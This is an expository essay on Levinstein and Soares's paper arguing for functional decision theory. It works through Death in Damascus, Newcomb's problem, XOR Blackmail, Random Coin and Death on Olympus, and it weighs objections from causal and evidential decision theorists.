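# "Cheating Death in Damascus": Levinstein and Soares on functional decision theory

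## The Death in Damascus problem and the two standard theories

Decision theory is the study of what an agent should choose, given her beliefs and desires. Its two leading accounts are evidential decision theory (EDT), under which one should choose the act that is the best evidence of a good outcome, and causal decision theory (CDT), under which one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue that both fail. They propose a third account, functional decision theory (FDT), under which one should choose the act that would be best as the output of one's decision algorithm, wherever that output matters. The title refers to a puzzle in which Death has promised to meet a man the next day. The man must decide whether to leave town, but Death has already foreseen his decision.

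In a draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* for the May 2017 Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle, Soares and Levinstein (2017) argued that both standard theories face "fatal counterexamples". Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and Benjamin Levinstein was a philosopher at Rutgers University. MIRI introduced the draft in a March 2017 post, *New paper*, claiming that FDT outperforms all earlier theories in every problem the paper considers. That claim is too strong, since an EDT agent does exactly as well as an FDT agent in the Damascus problem. MIRI reported in its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper, and the journal published a revised version in May 2020 with Levinstein's name first. The abstract of the journal manuscript,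 *Cheating Death in Damascus*, still includes the word "fatal", but the published abstract has only "counterexamples".

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), also written for MIRI, makes the same case at greater length. It starts from older problems, chiefly Newcomb's problem, on which philosophers have disagreed for half a century. Levinstein and Soares accept that such a contested case cannot settle the matter, so they look for problems where they expect people's intuitions to agree. They model these problems on Death in Damascus.

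### Two ways to value an act

EDT and CDT share most of their arithmetic. The agent considers the states the world might be in and has a credence in each, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. She also has a utility for each outcome, a number for how good she takes it to be. The value of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, with her credences as the weights. The theories part over which credences to use:

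EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s)

Here a is an act, s is a state, u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s, and Σ sums over all the states. P(s | a) is the agent's credence in s on the supposition that she in fact does a, so it takes into account anything her act would be evidence for. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One draws the situation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, sets the act to a as if from outside, and follows the change along the arrows leading out of the act. Everything else keeps its earlier probability.

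Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Someone who heard that a sensible person took the $1 would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. P(s | a) reflects this inference. But picking up the $1 doesn't cause such a stranger to be there. If an agent who took the $100 had taken the $1 instead, she would just have been poorer, and "do" represents this second kind of reasoning.

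The two formulas usually agree, because what an act is evidence for is usually what it causes. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The problem involves a predictor, an agent or process that forecasts what the chooser will do and fixes part of the situation beforehand according to that forecast. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the chooser would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has left by the time the chooser decides whether to take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

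Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth only $11,000, because someone who takes both will most likely find the opaque box empty. Under CDT, the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses. If q is the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Taking both causally dominates taking one, meaning that it does better in every state of the world that the agent cannot causally affect. So the CDT agent takes both boxes and typically leaves with $1,000, while the EDT agent takes one and typically leaves with $1,000,000.

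In the smoking lesion problem, CDT does better than EDT. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated in this imaginary world only because an arterial lesion causes both the love of smoking and the disease. An agent would enjoy smoking and can't check whether she has the lesion. CDT permits her to smoke, which does no harm. EDT tells her not to, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining would do nothing to remove it. David Lewis called this kind of reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news", and Levinstein and Soares agree. They want a theory that, like CDT, doesn't recommend acts merely because they would be good news, but that also takes proper account of predictors, which they think CDT fails to do.

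### The appointment in Aleppo

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, introduced causal decision theory and, in the same chapter, a story that has been a problem for it since. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo that night. The next day Death knocks at his door there and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used the tale in a 1933 play, and Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes versions from the ninth century or earlier.

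Gibbard and Harper turned the tale into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, written weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and a person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in that day. So wherever the man is tomorrow, he will have strong evidence that the book names that place.

In this form nothing favours either city. Levinstein and Soares put a price on the journey. The agent is in Damascus and values her life at $1,000. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicts her perfectly, made his prediction yesterday and must stick to it. (Perfection only keeps the sums simple; little changes if Death is nearly perfect.) The payoffs in dollars are:

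| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

The choice is easy for an EDT agent. Given that she stays, Death is in Damascus and she gets 0; given that she flees, he is in Aleppo and she gets −1. So she stays and saves the dollar. An FDT agent also stays, but for a different reason.

The CDT agent cannot get there so quickly. Death chose his city yesterday, so her act has no effect on it, and her credence that he is in Damascus must be the same under do(stay) as under do(flee). But what is that credence? She knows that Death has foreseen her choice, so she should think him exactly as likely to be in Damascus as she thinks herself likely to stay. Call that credence p. Then

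U(stay) = 1000(1 − p)

U(flee) = 999p − (1 − p) = 1000p − 1

Suppose she starts out 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is worth 100 and fleeing is worth 899, so she inclines towards Aleppo. She notices this and becomes more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. By the time her confidence in staying has fallen to 10%, staying is worth 900 and fleeing is worth 99, so the same reasoning starts to incline her back towards Damascus.

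Philosophers call this decision instability. A verdict is stable if it does not change when the agent becomes confident of following it, and the CDT agent has no stable verdict here. Armendt points out that Newcomb's problem gives CDT no such trouble, because the more certain an agent is that she will take both boxes, the more certain she is that the opaque box is empty, and taking both still looks better by $1,000. In Death in Damascus, neither act dominates, so which act looks better depends on where she thinks Death is, and that depends on what she thinks she will do. Certainty makes the problem worse, because if she is sure she will go to Aleppo, then either she stays in Damascus and was wrong about herself, or she goes and does what she herself considers the inferior act.

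### Deliberation and its equilibrium

Levinstein and Soares reject the option of concluding that CDT has no answer in such cases, because a general theory of rational action ought to cover them. They turn to the best available repair, which rests on a model of deliberation that Brian Skyrms developed in the 1980s. In Skyrms's model, a decision is a process, and the agent's evaluations along the way are evidence about what she will do. When she sees that fleeing looks better, and knows that she tends to do what looks better, she should raise her credence that she will flee, though not all the way to 1. She then revises her credence about Death's whereabouts to match and evaluates her options again.

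Whether she swings back and forth or glides depends on how large her steps are, but if the corrections shrink suitably she settles down. She comes to rest at a deliberational equilibrium, the state of belief about her own choice at which the live options look equally good, so that further reflection changes nothing. In the priced version of Damascus one finds it by setting the two values equal:

1000(1 − p) = 1000p − 1

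This gives 2000p = 1001, so p = 0.5005. She ends up very slightly more confident that she will stay than that she will flee, entirely because of the $1 fare. Each act is then worth 499.50 by the CDT formula, even though she knows that Death never misses and that she will end up with either 0 or −1.

The equilibrium determines what she should believe about her choice, but the two main defenders of the repair disagree about what she should then do. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that earlier critics misapplied CDT by having agents choose before they had considered all the available information about what their acts would cause. In Damascus that information includes her own leanings, which she can freely consult. Once she has considered all of it, the two cities are tied, and Joyce thinks she may go to either.

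Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. An agent who is certain she will flee violates this maxim, because she would already rather stay. Arntzenius therefore requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium, and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that, under mild assumptions, an equilibrium always exists. But on this view decision theory assesses only the agent's credences about what she will do, not whether the acts themselves are rational, which Arntzenius admits is "odd, to say the least". Levinstein and Soares find this unattractive because people want a decision theory to guide what they do.

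Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither addition. The theory applies at every moment of deliberation, with whatever credences the agent has at that moment, and a later endorsement that differs from an earlier one is an update on new information. Deliberation takes time and effort, so it can be rational to stop before equilibrium, and an agent who sees where her reasoning is heading can just pick. This is sensible practical advice, but it means that someone who stops at 90% confidence that she will stay in Damascus should pay the fare and go to Aleppo, where Death will be.

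Levinstein and Soares also give the agent a mental coin that she can weight as she likes. They argue that an agent in equilibrium will want a coin that matches her credences, sending her to Damascus with probability 0.5005. A coin with a 0.6 chance of Damascus would raise her credence in staying to 0.6, where fleeing is worth 599 and staying 400, so she would no longer be willing to let the coin decide. In the draft, Soares and Levinstein had defended the matching coin by appealing to calibration. They argued that someone who regularly expects to do a thing half the time, but predictably does it nine times in ten, has overlooked evidence about herself. Because the coin is pseudo-random, Death can predict it but the agent cannot. She therefore dies whether it sends her to Damascus, as it does slightly more than half the time, or to Aleppo.

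In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz, who is sympathetic to CDT, shows that a coin of this kind puts the equilibrium itself in doubt. Suppose death has a utility of −10 and survival 0. In Skyrms's model, being perfectly undecided between the cities is worth −5, the average of the two options. But if Death can foresee how the indecision will resolve, remaining undecided means certain death and is worth −10. From that state, a firm decision for either city looks better, at −5, yet each firm decision undermines itself as before. Schwarz therefore has no stable state to recommend and is unsure what to recommend instead. A commenter replied that agents don't choose indecision, so its low score should not count against the equilibrium. Schwarz agreed that indecision isn't chosen, but maintained that a theory that permits agents to end up undecided must take into account how bad being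 undecided is for them.

Levinstein and Soares make a simpler objection, which applies even without the coin. On Joyce's reading, the agent may pay $1, travel to Aleppo and die there. She can tell herself that she would have lived if she had stayed, and CDT counts this as true because Death was in Aleppo. If she had stayed, she could have told herself the same about fleeing. Levinstein and Soares call this "cold comfort", because she knew all along that she would die wherever she went, and they ask why she should pay $1 for it.

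MIRI's announcement overstates the point when it says that a CDT agent will give up "arbitrary amounts of utility" to flee Death. If the fare is c dollars, the same equation gives p = (1000 + c)/2000 as her probability of staying, so the higher the fare, the less likely she is to flee. At $500 she flees one time in four and wastes $125 on average, and at $1,000 she stays for certain. A causal decision theorist might well dismiss losses of that size, or answer that the calculation already includes the fare. The 499.50 is harder to dismiss, because it means that CDT values each city at about half a life even though she is certain to die in either. She would therefore buy a real chance of escape only if it were worth more than that, and Levinstein and Soares go on to exploit this weakness with a coin that Death cannot predict.

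## How functional decision theory reaches a stable verdict

The CDT agent in Damascus reaches no stable verdict because she holds Death's location fixed while she imagines changing her own. An FDT agent treats Death's forecast as depending on her decision, even though she does not cause the forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this kind of dependence with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each. Anyone who sees the first display 7336 can be fairly sure that the second does too, though neither affects the other. A human calculator and one built by aliens who had worked out arithmetic independently would match just as well, so the match doesn't require a common cause such as shared descent from human inventions. Both displays depend on what the sum is. The chance of a fault in either machine weakens this link but doesn't remove it.

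This relation is called subjunctive dependence. Something subjunctively depends on an agent's decision algorithm if it would be different had the algorithm's output been different, whether or not the link is causal. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down what a calculator in Paris displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still have been pink if the Paris one had been green.

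### Intervening on the algorithm

An FDT agent thinks of herself as running a decision algorithm, a function that takes in her beliefs, values and observations and returns an act. She values an act by this formula:

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(FDT(P, G) = a)) · u(a, s)

P stands for her credences and G for a graph of dependencies, including ones that aren't causal. FDT(P, G) is her algorithm's output on those inputs. The formula differs from CDT's only in what follows "do".

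In CDT's graph for Damascus, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to her act and to Death's location, and from both of these to the outcome. The CDT agent intervenes on her act, which does not affect Death's location. FDT's graph replaces the predisposition with the output of the agent's algorithm. The FDT agent intervenes on that output, which affects both her act and Death's location. The slogan in *Cheating Death in Damascus* is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." FDT still recommends an act, and the agent does not choose which algorithm to have. She asks what would follow if her algorithm returned "stay" and what would follow if it returned "flee".

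Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, require only that her decision procedure somehow influence the predictor's choice. Death therefore does not need a copy of her reasoning in his head and can use an appointment book instead. If the book is reliable, it lists her in Damascus because her algorithm returns "stay".

If the algorithm returns "stay", she stays in Damascus, Death is there and she gets 0. If it returns "flee", she goes to Aleppo, Death is there too and she gets −1. Staying is better, so she stays. Unlike the CDT values, these figures do not depend on how confident she is of staying. If Death is right only 99% of the time, whichever city she picks, staying is worth 10 and fleeing is worth 9.

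But an agent who is sure she will stay in Damascus is also sure that Death is there, which seems to give her a reason to leave. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the same objection about Newcomb's problem, where an FDT agent who is nearly certain that the opaque box is full might seem to have good reason to take both boxes. They reply that she can take both only if her algorithm outputs that choice, in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the opaque box empty. Likewise, when an FDT agent in Damascus imagines fleeing, she imagines a different entry in Death's appointment book. She thinks it is a mistake to vary her decision while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it, though she doesn't believe that anything travels back in time to change the book.

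A causal decision theorist will say that the book is already written, and that if it lists her in Damascus, she would live if she went to Aleppo. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a post based on his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, similarly says that if a Newcomb box is in fact empty, then in ordinary English someone who took only that box would get nothing. He grants that when the predictor is very reliable, "would" can also be read in a way that lets one reason back from the act to the forecast. He advised dropping the claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and saying only that she should evaluate an act by supposing that FDT outputs it. This is a better way to put the theory, and it shows that the verdict is stable because FDT specifies a supposition under which Death's location changes with the decision. Damascus alone can't show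 that this is the right supposition to decide by, because an EDT agent also compares 0 with −1 and stays.

### XOR Blackmail

Levinstein and Soares reject EDT because of XOR Blackmail, a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. ("XOR" is the exclusive "or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true.) They prefer it to the smoking lesion because defenders of EDT have an answer to the smoking lesion. An agent with the lesion would notice her craving, and once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. In XOR Blackmail, an EDT agent goes wrong even with perfect knowledge of herself.

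An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter if and only if either there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

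The EDT agent pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. If she has received the letter and pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000, but if she has received it and refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000.

The FDT agent asks what would follow from each output of her algorithm. Suppose the chance of termites is 10%. The table gives her results in dollars:

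| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm returns "pay" | No letter: −1,000,000 | Letter: −1,000 | −100,900 |
| Algorithm returns "refuse" | Letter: −1,000,000 | No letter: 0 | −100,000 |

Refusing is better by $900, which is $1,000 times the chance of no termites.

The manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* has a different figure. Its equation for paying uses a loss of $1,001,000 if there are termites and $1,000 if there are not. With a 10% chance of termites, that averages −$101,000, which is $1,000 worse than refusing. But an agent who would pay and has termites never gets the letter, so she never pays the $1,000. The equation therefore includes a case in which an infallible predictor has made a mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares criticise CDT agents for imagining exactly such cases. Refusing still comes out ahead when the error is corrected, unless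 termites are certain, in which case paying and refusing tie.

The 10% in the table is the chance of termites before any letter arrives. An FDT agent who is holding the letter and knows that she will refuse also knows that she has termites, but she leaves this out of the calculation. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version, a CDT agent conditions on what she observes, while an FDT agent intervenes on what her algorithm returns when it receives that observation, here a letter. Whether the letter arrives then varies with the output. If the FDT agent instead set the output to "pay" and then conditioned on having the letter, she would infer that there were no termites and pay, just as the EDT agent does. FDT also reaches its most disputed verdict, in a case called Bomb, because the agent does not condition on what she observes.

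People who would pay on getting the letter are on average $900 worse off than people who would refuse, since one in ten has termites in both groups. A defender of EDT can point out that among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, but the predictor selects the recipients to produce this difference. CDT agents also refuse, because paying has no effect on termites. The case therefore counts only against EDT, and Levinstein and Soares need Damascus as well to argue for a third theory.

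Isaacs and Levinstein think another case makes the point more strongly, because it needs no exotic predictor. Captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds they show him a light that is 90% reliable, green for freedom and red for torture. If he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red. After each round they erase his memory. He is certain that he always decides the same way when he sees red. If he doesn't pay, a red light leaves him 90% confident of torture. If he does pay, the red light might be one he rigged after the first round or might follow a green light he has forgotten, so his confidence falls to between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, though all he buys is a less informative light. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that this reasoning fails on one disputed view of what people can learn when they don't know where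 they are in time.

### Supposing the impossible

To apply FDT's formula, an agent must work out what would be true if the algorithm had a different output. But a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the algorithm returns "stay", it could no more return "flee" than 6288 + 1048 could equal 3159. Claims about what would be true if something impossible were true are called counterpossibles, and philosophers have no agreed theory of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs a fuller theory to succeed, though they think it is clear what depends on what in each of their cases.

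Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison suits an agent who is still deliberating, since she doesn't know what her algorithm will return, much as the mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true. But the objection about Damascus concerned an agent who is already sure that she will stay, and the reply required her to suppose something she takes to be mathematically false.

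Schwarz considers whether FDT's suppositions work like those in a proof by contradiction, where mathematicians suppose a falsehood and accept whatever follows from it. If they do, then had FDT recommended taking both boxes, the opaque box would have been empty, and it would also have held a million dollars and a round square. To avoid this, the agent has to block some inferences, but her probabilities may then be incoherent. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which entails that the algorithm does not have the output she is supposing. A probability function must give probability 1 to whatever follows from something with probability 1, and hers no longer does. It is then unclear what the average in FDT's formula means. Schwarz also asks whether she can hold fixed what FDT recommends in other problems. If she can't, she may choose an act because of the benefits of a different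 act in a different problem.

Schwarz suggests that the agent need not suppose anything impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops a similar idea into a defence of FDT, despite being a causal decision theorist. "My decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that the agent in fact runs, or it can mean whatever algorithm she has in the situation she is imagining. On the second reading, her algorithm could have returned "flee", because she could have had a different algorithm. In the same way, the number of planets could have been seven, although the number eight could not have been seven. Death would have foreseen her fleeing too, so FDT still recommends staying. Kocurek thinks that this reading also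 suits humans better, since most people don't know what algorithm they use.

Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks how well she would do if she had a different function. They rejected it because the predictor forecasts the function she actually has, so she would still need to imagine him forecasting as if that same function behaved differently. Kocurek's reading avoids this problem if the predictor would have tracked her whatever she was like, as Death presumably would. It is less clear that this reading works for a psychological twin, who reasons exactly as she does and faces the same choice in another room. Yudkowsky and Soares want the twin's choice to vary with hers, but if she had run a different algorithm, the twin might still have run the original one.

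The reading also doesn't help an agent who is certain which function she runs and stays certain while supposing that her algorithm returns "flee". For her, the two meanings of "my decision algorithm" coincide, so she is again supposing a mathematical falsehood. Kocurek allows that a person might get into this position after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its own source code is more likely to be in it, and FDT's developers had such agents in mind from the start.

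Kocurek has an answer to the worry that these agents' probabilities are incoherent. In Kocurek's view, to suppose the impossible is to reinterpret some of one's words. An agent might be certain of "A and not A" under an impossible supposition because she uses "not" in an unusual way within it. A theorist who uses "not" in the ordinary way can still describe her credences with a function that obeys the probability axioms. But Kocurek accepts that this leaves open which reinterpretations are reasonable. So it doesn't settle how likely Death would be to be in Aleppo if the very code the agent is running returned "flee". She has to rely on the graph for that, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out how to learn such graphs from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

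### Which predictors count

Whoever draws the graph has to decide which forecasts depend on the algorithm. Levinstein and Soares describe a Newcomb predictor who bases the forecast entirely on eye colour, because 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees that the forecast doesn't depend on her algorithm, so she takes both boxes.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks most predictors would be more like this one than like Death. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019), he imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. If most predictors are like this, FDT would recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of taking one box was supposed to motivate the theory. Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI,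 replied in the comments that FDT's supporters may not want to take one box when the predictor's methods are so weak. MacAskill answered that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's methods.

However, his example is weaker than it looks because EDT also recommends taking both boxes, as another commenter pointed out. An agent who knows that she is Scottish, and that the predictor considers only this, learns nothing more about the opaque box from her choice. The example would separate the theories only if the predictor used a trait that the agent can't observe in herself. The problem would then resemble the smoking lesion, where many philosophers think EDT gives the wrong answer.

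MacAskill's next objection is about the boundary between a predictor and a mere correlation. Suppose some physical process, like the lesion, both inclines people to take one box and puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that someone inspects the process and puts the money in accordingly. MacAskill assumes that FDT would then recommend taking only one, and he finds it arbitrary that adding this person should change the recommendation. One could also make the process itself gradually more complicated until it amounted to a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

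A MIRI employee who had edited the Damascus paper denied the first step, arguing that the process still comes before the decision and does not depend on it, whoever inspects it. Demski replied to the second that every theory of this type has such jumps, since a small change can always reverse which of two nearly equal options is better. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent should take one box as soon as her algorithm's output shifts the chance of a full box by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is the $1,000 she gives up. If dependence is all or nothing, MacAskill's objection stands. Levinstein and Soares want imperfect copies of an algorithm to count too, but admit they have no theory of how similar a copy has to be.

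MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator identical to an ordinary one, except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign marks negative numbers for its users, the calculator works out the sum and then returns its negative, which is a different algorithm. If they use the sign to mark positive numbers instead, it runs the same algorithm in another notation. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. He argues that whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm likewise depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's symbols, and so FDT's advice does too.

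Demski called this "obviously a big challenge" but argued that other theories share the difficulty. CDT also takes its graph as given, and anyone who thinks that suffering depends on which computation a brain performs needs facts about computation too. He initially also argued that CDT must deal with counterpossibles because physics is mathematics, but withdrew this argument after another commenter objected that one can coherently ask what would happen if a physical system were suddenly in a different state.

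A more direct reply, also from the comments, is that the problem settles which reading matters. Death's forecast determines which city he goes to, so whatever symbols he uses, the one that sends him to Damascus means "stay". This does not address MacAskill's further worry that, with enough freedom in matching physical states to steps of a computation, some part of the US economy might also count as running the agent's algorithm. The agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with her decision. Demski agrees that a successful account of computation must rule this out, and considers doing so one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

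## The random coin and other cases against causal decision theory

Even without a settled account of when a forecast depends on an algorithm, one can compare the theories' advice in cases where it seems clear that it does. *Cheating Death in Damascus* next presents Random Coin, adapted from a story in "Dicing with Death" (2014) by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. The agent again meets Death in Damascus and values her life at $1,000, but the journey to Aleppo is now free. A stranger offers to sell her a coin for $1, and she can let the toss decide where she goes.

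This coin is truly random, unlike the pseudo-random mental coin in the original problem, which Death could foresee. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but can only guess how it will land. If she doesn't buy it, he predicts her perfectly.

Let d be the CDT agent's credence that Death is in Damascus. By her formula, staying is worth 1000(1 − d) and going to Aleppo is worth 1000d. These add up to 1,000, so the better city is always worth at least 500. The coin gives her an even chance of each city and costs $1, so it is worth their average minus 1, which is 499 whatever d is. She therefore declines it, and would even if it cost a cent, because an average can't exceed the larger value. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation defending CDT, reproduces Ahmed's own version, where survival is worth 10 and the fee is as small as one likes, and agrees that CDT doesn't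 recommend the toss.

The FDT agent considers what would follow from each output of her algorithm. If it returned "stay" or "flee", Death would be in the city she chose and she would get 0. If it returned "buy", Death could predict only that she would randomise, so she would survive half the time. Buying is worth 499 to her, so she buys. If Death is imperfect and foresees her choice of city with probability q, each city is worth 1000(1 − q) to her. She therefore buys once q exceeds 0.501, while the CDT agent declines at every q.

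Yudkowsky and Soares use higher stakes. In their version, survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing costs $1,000 and the random coin still costs $1. They write that a CDT agent who follows Joyce's method values her pseudo-random coin at $500,500, but this seems to be a slip for $499,500. At the equilibrium they give, she is 50.05% confident that she will stay and therefore that Death is in Damascus, so staying offers her a 49.95% chance of $1,000,000. The truly random coin is also worth $499,500 to her before she pays for it, since half the time it sends her on the $1,000 journey. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected figure, because she turns down a real 50% chance of living to save $1.

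### Replies from causal decision theorists

Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse to buy the coin in practice. But they concede in a note that the case counts only against Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and that some other version might recommend buying it.

Lu argues that an agent who wants to randomise can do it for free. An undecided CDT agent might already work like a chance device, and if not, she could toss the penny she was about to hand over. This argument changes the problem, which stipulates that Death foresees where she will go unless she buys the coin.

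Lu then asks how Death could foresee the end of the agent's indecision but not the toss. If he fits statistical models to her past behaviour, they will be a poor guide to a situation she has never been in. If he simulates her reasoning, Lu thinks the simulation will stop where her reasoning does, at a tie between the cities. She can't tell how she will break the tie, and Lu concludes that Death couldn't tell from a simulation either. This doesn't follow. A computer user can't guess the next number from a pseudo-random generator, but someone with the program and its starting value can work it out. Death only needs to simulate whatever breaks the tie as well.

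Lu also compares two goalkeepers, each of whom saves 99% of penalties. A kicker has a gadget that randomises her aim but leaves a small scar on her hand. One goalkeeper reads her movements as she kicks, and Lu agrees that she should use the gadget against him. The other makes his guess as she walks onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that against him the gadget would only give her a scar, and that Death is like this goalkeeper. Yet if he saves 99% of ordinary penalties, she will score on 1% of her kicks without the gadget and 50% with it. The example is persuasive only to someone who doubts that a goalkeeper could be that good with his eyes closed.

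Schwarz, in the post *Dicing with death*, has a better reply. He points out that the result depends on what exactly Death can foresee. The table gives the average result for each kind of agent, with survival worth 10:

| What Death can foresee | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the toss nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Only the toss | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − fee |
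| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four situations, because the CDT agent stays undecided and Death can't foresee where she will end up. An EDT or FDT agent who could choose to remain undecided would do equally well. CDT does worse in Random Coin, where Death foresees only how indecision ends.

Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision even there. As in the original problem, remaining undecided means certain death, and a firm decision for either city undermines itself. So does a decision to buy the coin. If the agent is sure she will toss it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and going straight to Aleppo then looks just as safe and saves the fee. So nothing she could do is acceptable under CDT. Schwarz suggests that the theory might give no verdict here, or that one might add a rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule ranks them by how well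 the agent can expect to do in each, deciding to toss the coin comes first.

That would be the kind of CDT Levinstein and Soares left room for. However, it recommends the coin only because the added rule takes into account that Death's location varies with what she decides. CDT tells her to ignore this when she compares acts, so anyone who adds the rule concedes much of what CDT's critics want.

Schwarz also tries to weaken the intuition that the agent should buy the coin. Suppose she would lose her arms if she tossed it. EDT could still recommend tossing it, and so could FDT, if she valued her life enough. But an agent who is confident she will toss the coin might well think that she could go straight to Aleppo, have the same chance of surviving and keep her arms. An FDT agent would answer that if she went straight to Aleppo, Death would have foreseen it. The loss of her arms makes buying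 the coin less obviously right, but it doesn't show which of these suppositions she should use.

EDT's success with the coin is not entirely secure either. An EDT agent buys the coin because she treats choosing a city as evidence that Death is there. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, applied a recent form of the self-knowledge defence, which EDT's supporters use in the smoking lesion problem, to Death in Damascus and found that it gives no settled answer. The agent's final choice depends on how her deliberation removes the correlation between her act and Death's location. If it removed the correlation completely, she would value the random coin just as a CDT agent does and decline it.

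### Death on Olympus

The abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* promises a case "in which the optimal action is causally dominated". This is Death on Olympus, and it doesn't depend on how a causal decision theorist deals with instability. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death fails to find her on the appointed day, she lives for ever, which she values at $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her. The payoffs in dollars are:

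| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Wherever Death is, the agent would do better in either city than on the mountain. Both cities causally dominate the climb, so a CDT agent goes to one of them, dies there and gets 0. If she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, she values each city at 500 and the climb at −1, even though she knows that people who choose a city get 0 and people who climb get 500. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever her algorithm sends her, so she compares 0, 0 and 500, and climbs. An EDT agent climbs too. The only version of CDT Levinstein and Soares know of that might recommend climbing is an unusual one by Wolfgang Spohn, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

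Everyone accepts some restriction on the principle that it is irrational to choose an option that does worse in every possible state. A student might reason that, whether she passes or fails her exam, she'll have a nicer evening if she doesn't revise, so she shouldn't revise. She would be wrong, because revising affects whether she passes. Comparing options state by state works only if the states don't depend on the choice. CDT requires that they not depend on it causally, while FDT requires that they not depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. Death's location does depend on that output, so an FDT agent doesn't consider the climb dominated.

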